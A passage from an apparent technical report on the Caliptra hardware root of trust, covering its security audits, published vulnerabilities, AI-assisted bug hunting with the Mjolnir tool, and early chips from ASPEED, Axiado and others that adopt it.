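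Whether to wait for a release after 2.0 depends on the product. Drive makers that want L.O.C.K. need 2.1 or later. ML-KEM, also new in 2.1, matters for any chip that exchanges keys to protect long-lived secrets, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once quantum computers are powerful enough. An accelerator that mainly needs secure boot and attestation can get both from 2.0. USB boot in 2.2 is convenient, but a chipmaker can use I3C or its own connection until then.

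The deadlines therefore probably led many projects that started in late 2024 or 2025 to choose 2.x. The steady arrival of new versions was probably a weaker reason to wait. This is an inference from the incentives, since chipmakers seldom explain such choices publicly. If it is right, many companies' first Caliptra chips will use RTL released in spring 2025 or later, and counting from the 2022 announcement makes those companies look slower than they were.

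## Audits and bugs found, 2023 to 2026

A company that waits for the first corrections to a Caliptra release is relying on other people to find the mistakes before its own chip is manufactured. CHIPS Alliance argues that open code makes the measurements behind attestation transparent. Open code makes a chip safer only if capable people read it and find mistakes in the ROM or the circuits before manufacture. Since 2022, paid auditors, academics, the founding companies' own security teams and AI agents have found flaws in Caliptra or OpenTitan.

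### How an OCP S.A.F.E. review works

Microsoft used to review the security of its data-centre hardware internally. In 2023 it founded OCP S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement) with Google and the Open Compute Project so that approved outside firms could do these reviews and vouch for them to others, according to Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems*.

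A review starts with a threat model, which describes what an attacker might want and be able to do. The manufacturer supplies design documents, circuit diagrams and access to its engineers, and the reviewer checks the manufacturer's threat model or writes one. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes three levels of review, each building on the one before. In Scope 1, reviewers look for flaws that could compromise a single component, largely by reading source code. In Scope 2, they examine how the components trust one another. Scope 3 covers physical attacks such as glitching and power measurement. In one recent Scope 3 review, Kondziela and colleagues' firm, NCC Group, quickly showed that glitching could plausibly defeat a device's secure boot.

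IOActive is another approved reviewer. Its *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) lists roots of trust among the parts that may need Scope 3 and recommends combining physical tests with an RTL review.

In a S.A.F.E. review, the reviewer sends the manufacturer a confidential report, retests the device after the manufacturer has fixed the problems, and can then issue a short signed report for publication. The review has no pass or fail result, but the reviewer can refuse to issue the short report if the manufacturer has withheld too much information. A manufacturer that wants to claim the endorsement must publish the short report. Otherwise, it can keep everything private.

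A published report is good evidence that a competent outsider examined one firmware version on one product. It is weaker evidence about an industry, because companies don't have to publish embarrassing results. Each new release needs its own review, which focuses on the changes.

Slides from CHIPS Alliance list S.A.F.E. audits among the Caliptra project's design principles. Many manufacturers combine a S.A.F.E. review with the audit required to use the Caliptra name, according to Keysight.

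### The 2023 audit of Caliptra

Microsoft hired NCC Group to review Caliptra in August and September 2023, under the scheme that NCC Group had been helping to design since May. Two consultants spent 30 person-days testing the ROM, the first mutable code and the runtime firmware of version 0.9. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) lists 26 vulnerabilities. The Caliptra team had correctly fixed every reported flaw by 13 October, according to *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023).

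The most dangerous flaw, in the ROM, let a malicious host chip interfere with a shared hashing circuit so that the ROM checked genuine firmware but loaded something else. In a finished chip, this would have been a permanent vulnerability in secure boot. The auditors found it before version 1.0, so the team could fix it with an ordinary code change.

Several other flaws affected the DICE Protection Environment, the service that lets the host's components use identities. One component could affect the measurements reported for another. An attacker could also corrupt the links between components, learn sensitive identifiers from the timing of responses, or fill the table of contexts and lock others out. The limits on contexts in version 1.0 address the last flaw.

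Caliptra's firmware is written in Rust, a language whose compiler prevents most memory errors. Programmers can switch off some of these protections in blocks marked "unsafe", and Caliptra had hundreds of these blocks. The auditors didn't have time to read them all, so they concentrated on those an attacker could reach. They found only one memory-corruption flaw, with low impact, and praised the choice of Rust.

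Kisliakov and colleagues were less impressed by the defences against glitching. Caliptra's software used counters and random delays to detect when a glitch had made the processor skip a function. This protected only the functions that developers had remembered to mark, and they had missed some critical ones. It also didn't protect reads of fuses and registers. Kisliakov and colleagues compared adding such defences to "playing whack-a-mole" and recommended hardware sensors, since an attacker who has the chip can keep trying until a glitch works. Caliptra's developers made further software improvements, but adding the sensors is largely the integrator's job.

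The auditors also noted that the host loaded Caliptra's firmware, so the chain of measurement began with the host rather than Caliptra. They wanted Caliptra to load its own firmware. Version 2.0 later moved toward this with subsystem mode.

The 2023 audit did not cover the RTL, although the auditors briefly checked the elliptic-curve circuits and found none of the common mistakes they were looking for. They had to use an outdated specification for the DICE Protection Environment because only members of the Trusted Computing Group could see the latest draft. They also could not audit the post-quantum accelerator or the second controller, which arrived with version 2.0. Caspia Technologies, which sells a tool for finding security flaws in RTL, has since audited Caliptra's design and disclosed some results while promoting new features of that tool (Caspia Technologies, 2026).

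### Checking circuits before and after manufacture

Engineers usually test a circuit by simulating it with many different inputs, but they can't try every combination. **Formal verification** uses mathematical proof to cover all of them. An engineer writes a rule, such as that the processor can never read a slot in the key vault, and a program tries to prove it or find a counterexample. A circuit can satisfy every rule and still have a flaw that nobody thought to write a rule against.

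Outside firms test Caliptra releases. For version 2.2, lowRISC, Google and Microsoft expanded the simulation tests for individual blocks, including the encryption circuits, the random number generator, the I3C connection and the processor. CHIPS Alliance wrote in August 2026 that the tests generate many random but valid inputs and record which situations they have covered.

Ordinary tests are poor at checking defences against glitches, because those defences do nothing while the circuit works normally. *SYNFI* (Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for checking them. The team, from Google, lowRISC, Graz University of Technology and a security company, built the tool and used it on OpenTitan before the first tape-out.

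SYNFI analyses the **netlist**, the list of logic gates and connections that software generates from the RTL. It makes two copies of part of the circuit and introduces a fault into one, for example by inverting a gate's output or holding it at zero. A solver then checks whether the faulty copy can produce a wrong result without raising an alarm. If it can't, the defences work against that fault. Engineers can repeat this for each gate and test several faults at once.

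OpenTitan's circuit for AES, a standard encryption method, had no defences against fault attacks at the time. Nasahl and colleagues found that a single fault in its round counter, its handshake signals or certain control circuits could break its security. They designed countermeasures, tested them with SYNFI and contributed them to the project early enough to improve the chip. They also verified that the existing defences stop an attacker from glitching a production chip into its debug state, and that the duplicate processor catches faults in the program counter. These results depend on the types and numbers of faults the team modelled.

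Tests on real silicon come later but can reveal problems that a model leaves out. Fraunhofer AISEC tested OpenTitan chips with the design teams at Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton. The tests led to several hardening measures and tooling improvements for future tape-outs, but changes to the circuits can't help the Earl Grey chips already in Chromebooks. The institute has since become an official testing partner and will test designs, including post-quantum circuits, before and after tape-out. In its announcement, the institute describes the evaluation as independent and gives no details of individual flaws.

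### Power leaks in Adams Bridge

Caliptra's post-quantum accelerator, Adams Bridge, received outside scrutiny before version 2.0 was finished. In *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA*, Karabulut and Azarderakhsh recovered parts of its secret signing key with a 99.99% success rate from 10,000 recordings of power use. Earlier attacks of this kind on similar hardware had needed at least 66,000. (Merve Karabulut, of Florida Atlantic University, is not the Emre Karabulut who helped design the accelerator.)

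The leak came from a shortcut in the circuit's arithmetic. The circuit also cleared its registers to protect secrets, which made the leak easier to exploit. The researchers tested an early, unmasked version from October 2024, running it on reconfigurable hardware rather than a Caliptra chip. The designers later added masking that covers the multiplication step this attack targeted.

Saarinen examined the protected version in May 2025. He simulated 11,000 signatures, counted how many bits changed in each clock cycle, and compared runs that used the same secret with runs that used different ones. The two groups were clearly distinguishable. The largest difference appeared when the circuit unpacked the secret key, a step without masking, but the masked circuits also showed signs of leakage.

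Saarinen did not recover a key. He noted that the accelerator handles many bits at once, which may make it hard to isolate any one in practice. A simulation also lacks the electrical noise of a real chip. The designers' tests found no leak but covered only what Bisheh-Niasar and colleagues call "critical datapaths", so both results could be correct. Customers still have reason to want independent measurements of finished chips.

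Saarinen also found a weakness in how the hardware and firmware split signature checking. For some malformed signatures, the accelerator's output could look like that of a successful check, so the firmware has to reject them separately. The firmware developers had added that check in March, but the requirement was missing from the hardware documentation. After Saarinen's report, the project agreed to add a warning there. He suspected that an attacker might glitch the firmware's check, but could not test this on the unfinished design.

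### The advisories of 2026

In October 2023, the CVE Program, which runs the main public catalogue of security flaws, authorised the Caliptra project to publish its own entries. (The date comes from the CVE Program's *Wren Security Added as CVE Numbering Authority (CNA)* (2023), a notice about another member of the same batch.) Between June and August 2026, the project published five advisories for its core ROM and firmware.

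Three of them concern Caliptra's runtime firmware, which chipmakers can update. The most severe, *CVE-2026-5818* (2026), scores 7.2 out of 10. The firmware misinterpreted the result of a check, which let a privileged attacker bypass verification of the second controller's firmware during an update. Nvidia's offensive security team found the flaw. In *CVE-2026-7328* (2026), which scores 6.8, missing permission checks could let a privileged attacker disrupt the service. In *CVE-2026-6458* (2026), which scores 5.1, an encryption function could fail to protect the beginning of a message against tampering.

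The other two are harder to repair because they affect the ROM. Caliptra's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) has a severity score of only 5.6, partly because the attacker must already control the second controller's firmware. But that attacker can change Caliptra's firmware between the check and the loading while attestation still reports the hash of the genuine version, which defeats the purpose of measured boot. The flaw is the same type of mistake as the most dangerous one in the 2023 audit, but in a later part of the design. It affects ROM versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 and is fixed in 2.1.2.

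CVE-2026-11836 is a low-severity flaw in Caliptra's ROM and firmware. Permission to debug one device could also work on another that shares the same unlocking authority. A firmware update fixes only part of the problem.

All five advisories list only 2.x versions, so they require no fixes from chipmakers that used Caliptra 1.x. A company that has already made chips with ROM 2.1.0 or 2.1.1 must either keep attackers out of the second controller or make new chips.

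### AI agents look for bugs

In November 2026, MacDonald and colleagues published the largest test so far of AI bug-finding in open roots of trust. Their system, Mjolnir, divides the work among several AI agents. One studies the project and summarises its design. Others each examine one source file and report possible bugs. Another merges duplicates, and a reviewer agent tries to reject each remaining report. Another agent then writes a test to reproduce the bug in the project's own test environment, and the reviewer examines the result.

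Every agent that looks for or judges bugs receives the project's threat model, a document of at most 90 lines. Without that context, an agent can misread a root of trust's code. For example, OpenTitan deliberately checks some values twice in case a glitch corrupts the first check. An agent that doesn't know the reason may report the repetition as a mistake or overlook a place where the second check is missing.

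#### Known bugs

MacDonald and colleagues first needed bugs with known answers. They collected 34 that Caliptra's developers had fixed between April and October 2026, after the training data of the two Gemini models ended in March. They then ran Mjolnir on the March version of the code and compared it with the best of four simpler setups, each using a single type of agent with the same model:

| Type of known bug | Total | Mjolnir, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Best simple setup, Flash | Mjolnir, Gemini 4 Argon | Best simple setup, Argon |
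|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published advisory | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Fixed without an advisory | 22 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Missing extra protection | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 34 | 10 | 7 | 17 | 12 |

Mjolnir did better with both models, but even the stronger one missed half the bugs. With Flash, the first agents found 18 of the 34 bugs, but the sceptical reviewer then wrongly dismissed eight of them, including the ROM flaw in CVE-2026-11835. Both models missed ten of the 22 bugs that developers had fixed without an advisory. Most of these ten involved requirements in outside standards, or hardware conditions that must still hold after a reset. Each setup ran only once per model, so a difference of a few bugs could be chance.

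Judging by the affected files, a chipmaker could repair 16 of the 34 bugs after manufacture, because they affect only firmware that it can update. At least 11 involve the ROM, which can't be changed after manufacture. The other seven are in shared code, so whether they can be repaired depends on which programs use the faulty part. If these proportions are typical, roughly a third or more of Caliptra's security bugs become permanent unless somebody finds them before tape-out.

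Fifteen of the 34 bugs involve missing permission checks, faulty authentication, faulty signature checks, or a gap between checking something and using it. Hardly any are memory errors, which supports the 2023 auditors' view that Rust was a good choice. Rust can't determine which component should be allowed to issue a command, so people or AI agents who understand the design still have to check that.

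#### New bugs

MacDonald and colleagues also scanned six sets of current code from Caliptra, OpenTitan and the OpenPRoT firmware project for unknown bugs.

| Code | Lines | Reports that experts judged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra runtime firmware | 12,500 | 39 | 37 |
| Caliptra second controller: ROM and protocols | 12,800 | 10 | 9 |
| Caliptra DICE Protection Environment | 14,300 | 0 | 0 |
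| OpenTitan ROM_EXT | 1,300 | 3 | 3 |
| OpenTitan Earl Grey, top-level RTL | 23,500 | 5 | 5 |
| OpenPRoT services | 7,800 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 72,200 | 68 | 64 |

Of the 64 confirmed reports, 37 are on the runtime firmware and come from nine runs with three models. The other 27 come from a single scan of each of the other targets. The researchers didn't remove repeats between the nine runs, so the number of distinct bugs is lower than 64. Flash's 24 reports on the runtime firmware, for example, covered about 16 separate issues.

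The maintainers disagreed about some of the bugs counted as confirmed. Three Caliptra maintainers judged the reports on the runtime firmware without knowing which setup or model had produced them. When more than one judged the same report, they agreed 51% of the time, about as often as chance would predict. One maintainer gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the bug on its own, while the main reviewer also counted missing safeguards. MacDonald and colleagues settled the disputes themselves, and six of Flash's 24 confirmed bugs depend on their rulings.

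The definition of a bug was also broad. It included missing protection against physical attacks and ways to make the root of trust unavailable, and it didn't require an attack on real hardware. The total of 64 therefore doesn't mean there were 64 ways to take over a server.

All of Mjolnir's 24 reports on the runtime firmware using Flash counted as real, compared with 67% to 79% for simpler setups using the same model. Without the disputed reports, Mjolnir still scores 18 out of 18. Over five runs with Flash, it reported 25 issues, 16 of which appeared in only one run, so a project that scans its code once will miss many issues.

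The five confirmed bugs in Earl Grey's RTL may be the most awkward, because Earl Grey chips are already in Chromebooks. MacDonald and colleagues scanned recent source code and are withholding the details while the projects work on fixes, so it isn't clear whether those chips have the same flaws. If they do, new firmware might work around some of the flaws, but it can't change the circuits.

#### The authors' ties to the projects

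Four of the five authors did the work while at Google, which co-founded Caliptra, leads much of OpenTitan's development and makes both Gemini models. Carl Lundin lists Caliptra as his affiliation. Timothy Trippel co-wrote Caliptra's rules for contributors, and he and Miguel Osorio also worked on SYNFI. Only Stephen Herwig, of the university William & Mary, has no such tie listed in the paper.

These connections helped the authors write good threat models, so a team that knew the code less well might get worse results. The connections also give the authors an interest in showing that the tool works. The blind judging reduces that concern, but the authors' role in settling disputes weakens this safeguard. An early prototype of the tool found the missing permission checks in CVE-2026-7328, and three root-of-trust projects have used Mjolnir to check more than 800 proposed code changes in four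 months. Checking changes before release is probably its most valuable use, because developers can still correct the ROM and RTL.

### Does a shared design spread flaws or expose them?

Caliptra's founders accepted that one flaw in the shared code could affect chips from several companies at once. If the flaw is in the ROM, replacing all those chips could take years. Publication also lets attackers study the code as closely as defenders do. AI has made such study cheap. A Mjolnir run on Caliptra's runtime firmware with Gemini 4 Argon cost about $31. A criminal or an intelligence agency that found a ROM flaw first could keep it secret and use it for as long as the chips remained in service.

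Defenders of the shared design reply that many companies examining one design will find its flaws sooner. Nvidia's security team, for example, found CVE-2026-5818, and the corrected firmware was then available to every company using Caliptra. Nvidia would have had no access to a private AMD design and much less reason to search it for flaws. Keeping a design private doesn't stop determined attackers from studying it either. Shen and Qin reverse-engineered AMD's hardware, and researchers already use AI agents to find flaws in firmware without its source code.

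The reply is convincing for firmware, because each chipmaker doesn't have to discover the bug itself. Each still has to sign and distribute the fix for its own products, and a slow one will leave its customers exposed. For the ROM and the circuits, early scrutiny helps only the companies that haven't manufactured their chips yet. The most useful safeguards are therefore to spend heavily on review before each release and to be cautious about taping out with a new ROM. Differences between versions also limit the damage somewhat, since a flaw in version 2.1 may not exist in 1.x.

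Publishing source code doesn't guarantee that people will scrutinize it. Microsoft paid for the 2023 audit, Nvidia staff found the most severe flaw of 2026, and most of Mjolnir's authors worked at Google. Academics such as Saarinen made important discoveries that required the source code, but companies with a stake in the design did most of the known bug-finding. If those companies lost interest, the code would remain public, but far fewer skilled people might read it.

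Nobody can tell from these results whether Caliptra has fewer flaws than a closed design, because AMD and other chipmakers don't publish comparable tests of their private code. A long list of bugs may mean that a design is poor or that its reviewers are thorough. Caliptra's record is good evidence of thorough review, since reviewers have found many problems before they could reach a chip.

### From published code to a physical chip

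Anyone with Caliptra's published firmware and the same build tools can, in principle, rebuild the firmware and compare its hash with the one in a chip's attestation report. The circuits have no equivalent check. Software converts the RTL into a netlist using a library of gates specific to the factory, other tools arrange and connect the gates, and the factory turns the resulting layout into silicon. The libraries and layouts are usually secret, so an outsider can't repeat the process and compare the results.

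These steps can also remove security features unintentionally. To save space, tools delete logic that seems unnecessary, which can include duplicate circuits that exist only to detect glitches. Nasahl and colleagues therefore analysed the netlist rather than the RTL.

Attestation can't show whether a chip's circuits have been altered. The certificate shows that the manufacturer vouches for the chip's identity, and the measurements cover firmware and settings. If someone had altered the circuits that take the measurements, the chip could still send a normal report. A laboratory could remove a chip's layers and photograph them, but this destroys the chip, and the laboratory would need the manufacturer's private layout for comparison. Even a perfect match would apply only to the chip examined.

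The best practical evidence comes from reviewers who can see the manufacturer's private design files and also attack the finished chip. IOActive recommends this combination for roots of trust, and Fraunhofer's work on OpenTitan included the physical tests. Physical tests can show that a sample resists particular attacks, but they can't prove that every circuit matches the published code. The 2023 Caliptra audit covered only source code, so it provides no evidence about how well any manufactured chip resists physical attacks.

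## The first chips with Caliptra, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, CHIPS Alliance congratulated AMD, ASPEED and Axiado on the "successful integration" of Caliptra 1.x into their products. That phrase could describe a chip at almost any stage, from announcement through customer samples and mass production to installation in a customer's data centre, a process that can take years. ASPEED had only delivered samples of its chip at the time, so AMD and Axiado did not necessarily have Caliptra products on sale either.

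### AMD's unnamed product

CHIPS Alliance did not name the AMD product, and no public source appears to identify it. The server processors AMD was selling at the time are unlikely candidates. The "Genoa" generation went on sale in November 2022, a month after the draft specification, so it can't contain the finished design. The next generation, "Turin", came out three days before CHIPS Alliance published its list, but AMD would have had to send it to the factory well before then, and Caliptra 1.0 dates only from February 2024.

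Axiado demonstrated its Caliptra chip with both generations. In one demonstration, the chip requested evidence from a Genoa server over SPDM. Any device that supports SPDM can answer such a request, so the exchange doesn't show that the AMD processor contains Caliptra.

AMD had most likely integrated the Caliptra RTL into a processor that was still in development, more plausibly one of its 2026 server chips than anything it sold in 2024.

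### ASPEED's AST2700

The Taiwanese company ASPEED has 70% of the world market for BMCs, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Its AST2700 is the best-documented chip with Caliptra. ASPEED's (2024) announcement described the chip's processors and connections but did not mention Caliptra. A year later, ServeTheHome's *This is the ASPEED AST2700 Next-Gen BMC* listed Caliptra among the new features. The site's reporter had seen the chip on a Pegatron server module at the Computex trade show.

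The strongest evidence is a proposal by an ASPEED engineer, Lee (2026), in *hw/arm*, to add the AST2700's root of trust to QEMU, an open-source emulator that runs a chip's software without the chip. Lee writes that the AST2700 family has a Caliptra 1.2 core on the die and describes how the real chip starts. A small boot processor releases Caliptra from reset and loads Caliptra's firmware through the mailbox. Caliptra verifies the firmware and starts it. The boot processor then uses Caliptra's services while it prepares the rest of the chip, and the main Arm processors start only after that. This is passive mode, in which ASPEED's own code controls the boot.

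#### Which version it contains

ASPEED has given conflicting accounts of which Caliptra version the AST2700 uses. In June 2026, ASPEED (2026) announced that its entire product line on display, including the AST2700, had "fully adopted" Caliptra 2.x. Staff at its Computex booth repeated this. But a deputy general manager in ASPEED's cloud business told a reporter that the AST2700 uses version 1.2 and that only the newer chips use 2.x, according to iThome's *導入Caliptra 2.x安全架構，信驊於Computex 2026積極展現晶片級資安布局，PQC支援亦成焦點*.

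The engineer and the manager are almost certainly right, because both gave the specific version and customers had AST2700 samples more than a year before the 2.0 RTL came out. A buyer who relied on the press release could expect ML-DSA attestation from a chip that has no circuits for it.

Even version 1.2 is newer than the first samples. If the production chip has the 1.2 ROM, ASPEED must have changed the silicon after early 2024, since a ROM can't be updated. *ast27x0* (Jamin Lin, 2026), boot code by another ASPEED engineer, is some evidence of such changes because it supports chip revisions A1 and A2. Chipmakers usually call the first version of the silicon A0, so these would be the second and third.

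Jamin Lin's code also shows why the presence of Caliptra doesn't guarantee its use. The code first tries to start the chip from a Caliptra manifest, a list of the firmware to load, and falls back to an older boot format if that fails. The fallback helps developers, but on a production chip an attacker could deliberately damage the manifest to force the older route, which would be dangerous unless that route had equally strict checks. The code is a stand-in for the emulator, so it does not establish whether production chips behave this way.

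#### When production began

Customers received samples in early 2024, and ASPEED initially expected mass production in 2025. By November 2024, its chairman, Chris Lin, expected production to ramp up in 2026. In May 2025 the forecast was the first quarter of 2026, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

ASPEED doesn't appear to have published the actual start date, but later reports narrow it down. In June 2026, Chris Lin said AST2700 shipments would increase rapidly in 2027, according to Central News Agency's *ASPEED* (2026). In September, analysts cited in SETN's *信驊敲定「神教」長約 鎖定AI晶片產能至2028年底！本土法人報告曝* (2026) said the AST2700 made up a growing share of ASPEED's shipments. ASPEED was therefore selling the chip in commercial quantities by September 2026, perhaps since the first quarter, but most of the growth was still to come.

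Neither ASPEED's announcements nor these press reports identify a data centre where the chip is running. ServeTheHome expected it mainly in servers with PCIe 6, the next generation of the connection between a processor and its add-in cards. A BMC usually enters service with a new server model, so ASPEED could ship the chip several months before it is deployed.

#### ASPEED's newer chips

Three newer ASPEED chips use Caliptra 2.x. The AST1040 is a satellite management controller, which helps a BMC supervise the many separate computers in a dense AI rack. The AST1840 does the same job and adds a block of programmable logic from Lattice Semiconductor, which server makers can use for their own functions. The AST1080 is a discrete root of trust for a whole server and can run the open OpenPRoT software.

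The circuits in ASPEED's AST1840 can change after manufacture. ASPEED had previously combined a management chip with Lattice's programmable logic, but the logic could start by itself with no further check on its configuration. After discussions with cloud companies, ASPEED put Caliptra in the AST1840 to authenticate the configuration before the logic starts. Otherwise, an attacker who replaced the configuration could change what the hardware does without touching ordinary firmware.

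ASPEED and Lattice expected the AST1840 to be available in the third quarter of 2026, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *ASPEED and Lattice Partner to Deliver Flexible Server Management* (2026). But in June ASPEED had not decided which Caliptra 2.x release the three chips would contain. It told iThome that the choice would depend on when each chip entered mass production, and that it expected version 2.2 in 2027. So "available" probably meant samples, at least for any chip that would wait for 2.2.

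### Axiado's optional Caliptra

Axiado sells security processors that can manage a server and act as its root of trust. The company said it offered Caliptra 1.0 as an option, planned a demonstration for October 2023 and aimed to launch the product in 2024. The Caliptra project had scheduled the RTL's release for August 2023, which left too little time to manufacture a chip from it before the demonstration, so the demonstration probably used reconfigurable hardware or an earlier draft of the design.

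In a later, undated description, Axiado presents Caliptra as part of its chip design and offers two models for sale, the AX2000 and AX3000. It does not say outright that every unit of both models contains Caliptra. Still, if the description dates from around the time of CHIPS Alliance's list, this is the only direct offer to sell a Caliptra chip that clearly predates the AST2700's volume production.

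Axiado surrounds Caliptra with a proprietary block called the Secure Vault. The Vault starts from its own fixed code and loads Caliptra's firmware. Caliptra then measures the Vault's changeable firmware before the Vault runs it. Only the Vault can reach Caliptra's mailbox, so an attacker who takes over the main processors can't send Caliptra commands directly. But all measurements from the rest of the chip pass through the Vault's closed design, and Caliptra can't detect whether the Vault has altered them.

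Customers can also configure the Vault to bypass Caliptra and take the measurements itself. Two servers with the same Axiado model might therefore differ in whether their evidence comes from open or closed code. A remote verifier would have to inspect the certificates to find out.

### Drives, networking chips and other processors

Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm helped to develop L.O.C.K., the Caliptra feature for managing a drive's encryption keys. Their work shows interest from the drive industry, but not that any of them has put Caliptra in a drive. The best sign of progress comes from Samsung. Its engineers were due to speak at the Open Compute Project's October 2026 summit about certifying L.O.C.K. under FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic products, and to share lessons from "ongoing compliance efforts", according to CHIPS Alliance. A company has little reason to work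 on certification unless it is planning a product, but the summary of the talk doesn't name a drive.

The timing also makes a drive with L.O.C.K. unlikely before 2027. L.O.C.K. needs Caliptra 2.1, and the project announced its RTL in October 2025. A drive on sale by December 2026 would have gone from published RTL to finished product in 14 months, while ASPEED expected to take about two years just to get the AST2700 from samples to volume production. A drive could contain an earlier version of Caliptra, but it would not have L.O.C.K.

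The networking company Marvell is working on an extension that would make Caliptra the only source of encryption keys for the other hardware in a chip, such as the circuits that encrypt network traffic or memory. Caliptra would send each key over the chip's internal bus, encrypted for one block of circuits. The encryption would depend on a random secret generated at boot, a second secret built into the circuits, and the block's address, so the network circuits couldn't use a key intercepted on its way to the memory controller. Marvell and the programmable-chip company Altera planned to present version 1.0 of the specification at the October summit, so chips that implement it will come later.

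Other companies' involvement is even weaker evidence. An Intel employee was due to join a panel on AI outside large data centres that would discuss Caliptra, and an NXP engineer was to help present USB boot. The Caliptra project's website lists Marvell, Nuvoton and ScaleFlux, which makes storage chips, as community members. Companies can contribute for many reasons, including to influence a design they may use years later. Nuvoton also worked with Microsoft on Hydra, a secure BMC. Russinovich introduced Hydra alongside Caliptra in 2022, but that doesn't mean Hydra contains Caliptra.

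The table summarises the evidence as of early December 2026.

| Chip or company | Caliptra version | Latest known stage | Source | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPEED AST2700, BMC | 1.2 | Samples in early 2024; commercial shipments by September 2026 | ASPEED, Lee, SETN | Strong that it contains Caliptra, moderate on shipments, none on deployment |
| Axiado AX2000 and AX3000, security processors | 1.0, optional | On sale, probably since about 2024 | Axiado | Moderate; relies on the seller's own description |
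| ASPEED AST1840, management controller | 2.x | Announced June 2026; availability forecast for the third quarter | Semicon Leaders Asia | Moderate that it contains Caliptra, weak on availability |
| ASPEED AST1040 and AST1080 | 2.x | On display in June 2026 | iThome | Moderate that they contain Caliptra, none on shipments |
| AMD, unnamed product | 1.x | "Integration" announced October 2024 | CHIPS Alliance | Weak; no product to check |
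| Samsung, unnamed storage product | At least 2.1 for L.O.C.K. | Certification work in 2026 | CHIPS Alliance | Weak; suggests development |
| Marvell, Intel, NXP, Nuvoton, ScaleFlux | Unknown | Contributors or speakers | CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra project | None for any particular chip |

### What an outsider can audit

A chip such as the AST2700 uses Caliptra's open design directly, so outsiders can inspect that block and check its firmware hash against the published code. The rest of the AST2700's circuits are private. According to CHIPS Alliance's 2025 slides, Caliptra's RTL, ROM and firmware have been audited under OCP S.A.F.E., but an audit of the shared code doesn't cover ASPEED's finished chip. ASPEED also publishes a reference version of the software that loads the chip's other firmware, which lets outsiders read somewhat more of the boot process than Caliptra alone would.

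Rambus, which licenses chip designs to other companies, sells a proprietary root of trust "supporting the Caliptra specification". It runs alongside an unmodified Caliptra core and controls communication between Caliptra, the host processor and the rest of the chip, according to Design & Reuse's *Rambus Enhances Enterprise-Grade Security for Data Center and AI SoCs*. The arrangement resembles Axiado's Secure Vault, except that any chipmaker can license Rambus's product.

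Rambus offers defences against glitching and power measurement, help with certification, and commercial support. Caliptra leaves many of these to the integrator, so a small chipmaker could get a more secure chip by paying for them. Outsiders can still audit the Caliptra core, but for the block that handles Caliptra's messages they have to trust Rambus or a reviewer with access to its code. Rambus announced the product in September 2026 and named no customer, so it is not yet evidence of another chip with Caliptra.

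A company could go further and write a closed block that behaves as the specification requires. Its attestation reports might work with the same software, but outsiders couldn't inspect its source code. Buyers should therefore ask whether "supports Caliptra" means the open core is in the chip.

The Caliptra trademark gives the public no additional code to read, but the audit behind it is valuable because the auditor may be able to see private parts of the design. Neither ASPEED's June 2026 announcement nor Axiado's description of its chip mentions a trademark audit or a S.A.F.E. report on the finished product. Rambus prints a trademark symbol after Caliptra's name, but the symbol only marks the word as a trademark and doesn't mean that a product has passed the audit.

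Under the trademark rules, ASPEED's public claims should be backed by an audit. Its mistake about the AST2700's version suggests that nobody checks such claims very closely. A public register listing each audited chip with its RTL, ROM and firmware versions would settle such questions.

### Pressure from cloud customers

SemiAnalysis predicted in 2022 that Google and Microsoft would require Caliptra from their suppliers. A published purchasing rule would be much better evidence, but any such rule may be private, since large buyers often put technical requirements in confidential contracts. ABI Research says cloud companies are increasingly embedding Caliptra, but this general statement doesn't confirm that they require it or that any particular chip contains it.

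Cloud companies seem to be putting pressure on suppliers, though not through a formal rule. ASPEED designed the AST1840's security after discussions with cloud customers. Google's and Microsoft's plans to use L.O.C.K. could explain why Samsung is working on certification before it has announced a drive.

### Why management controllers came first

Caliptra's founders gave CPUs priority and expected BMCs to follow. The chips that can be confirmed arrived in a different order, probably because of several features of the BMC market.

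A management controller (BMC) can often rewrite the CPU's firmware, so a cloud company wants proof of what the BMC is running. ASPEED was also selling a separate root of trust, the AST1060, before it adopted Caliptra, so its customers already expected this kind of protection. To add Caliptra, a company like AMD has to work around its own established root of trust, which already controls the boot.

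Management controllers are also simpler and cheaper to make than leading server processors. TSMC makes the AST2700 on a 12-nanometre process, which is several generations old. Revising a chip costs far less on such a process than on the newest ones, so ASPEED could risk using a young design more easily than AMD or Nvidia could. If a controller is late, its maker can keep selling the previous model, as ASPEED did with the AST2600.

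Competition may also have helped. ServeTheHome names Axiado as a new rival to ASPEED, and Axiado was advertising Caliptra by 2023. Once one supplier offered cloud companies a feature that Google and Microsoft had helped design, the other had a strong incentive to match it.

Caliptra could spread quickly once the AST2700 replaces the older model, because of ASPEED's market share. Almost every server has a BMC, and AI racks have many. ASPEED estimated in May 2025 that a rack built around Nvidia's GB300 typically has 71 BMCs, compared with 15 for one based on the H100, two generations earlier. The racks on sale then could not have used volume-produced AST2700s, so these figures indicate Caliptra's potential market, not its current use.

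## AI accelerators and cloud companies' own processors up to December 2026

Management controllers can rewrite a server's firmware, but CPUs and accelerators handle customers' decrypted data and, in AI servers, the model's weights. Caliptra's four founders, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, all make these processors. CHIPS Alliance calls Caliptra a "committed intercept", or planned feature, for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server products. It gives no product names or dates and does not include Nvidia.

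Caliptra's founding companies rarely name the root-of-trust design in public descriptions of their current processors. Several descriptions mention a root of trust without naming its design, and some don't mention one at all. A chip could still include Caliptra even if its description doesn't mention it.

### Google's TPUs and Axion

In September 2024, Google Cloud listed a "Caliptra root of trust for measurement" among the components of Titanium, the security hardware in its servers. Google distrusts every cable, connector and circuit-board trace, so it wants the security boundary at the edge of each chip package. Caliptra's role is to give each package an identity and measure the firmware on "CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs".

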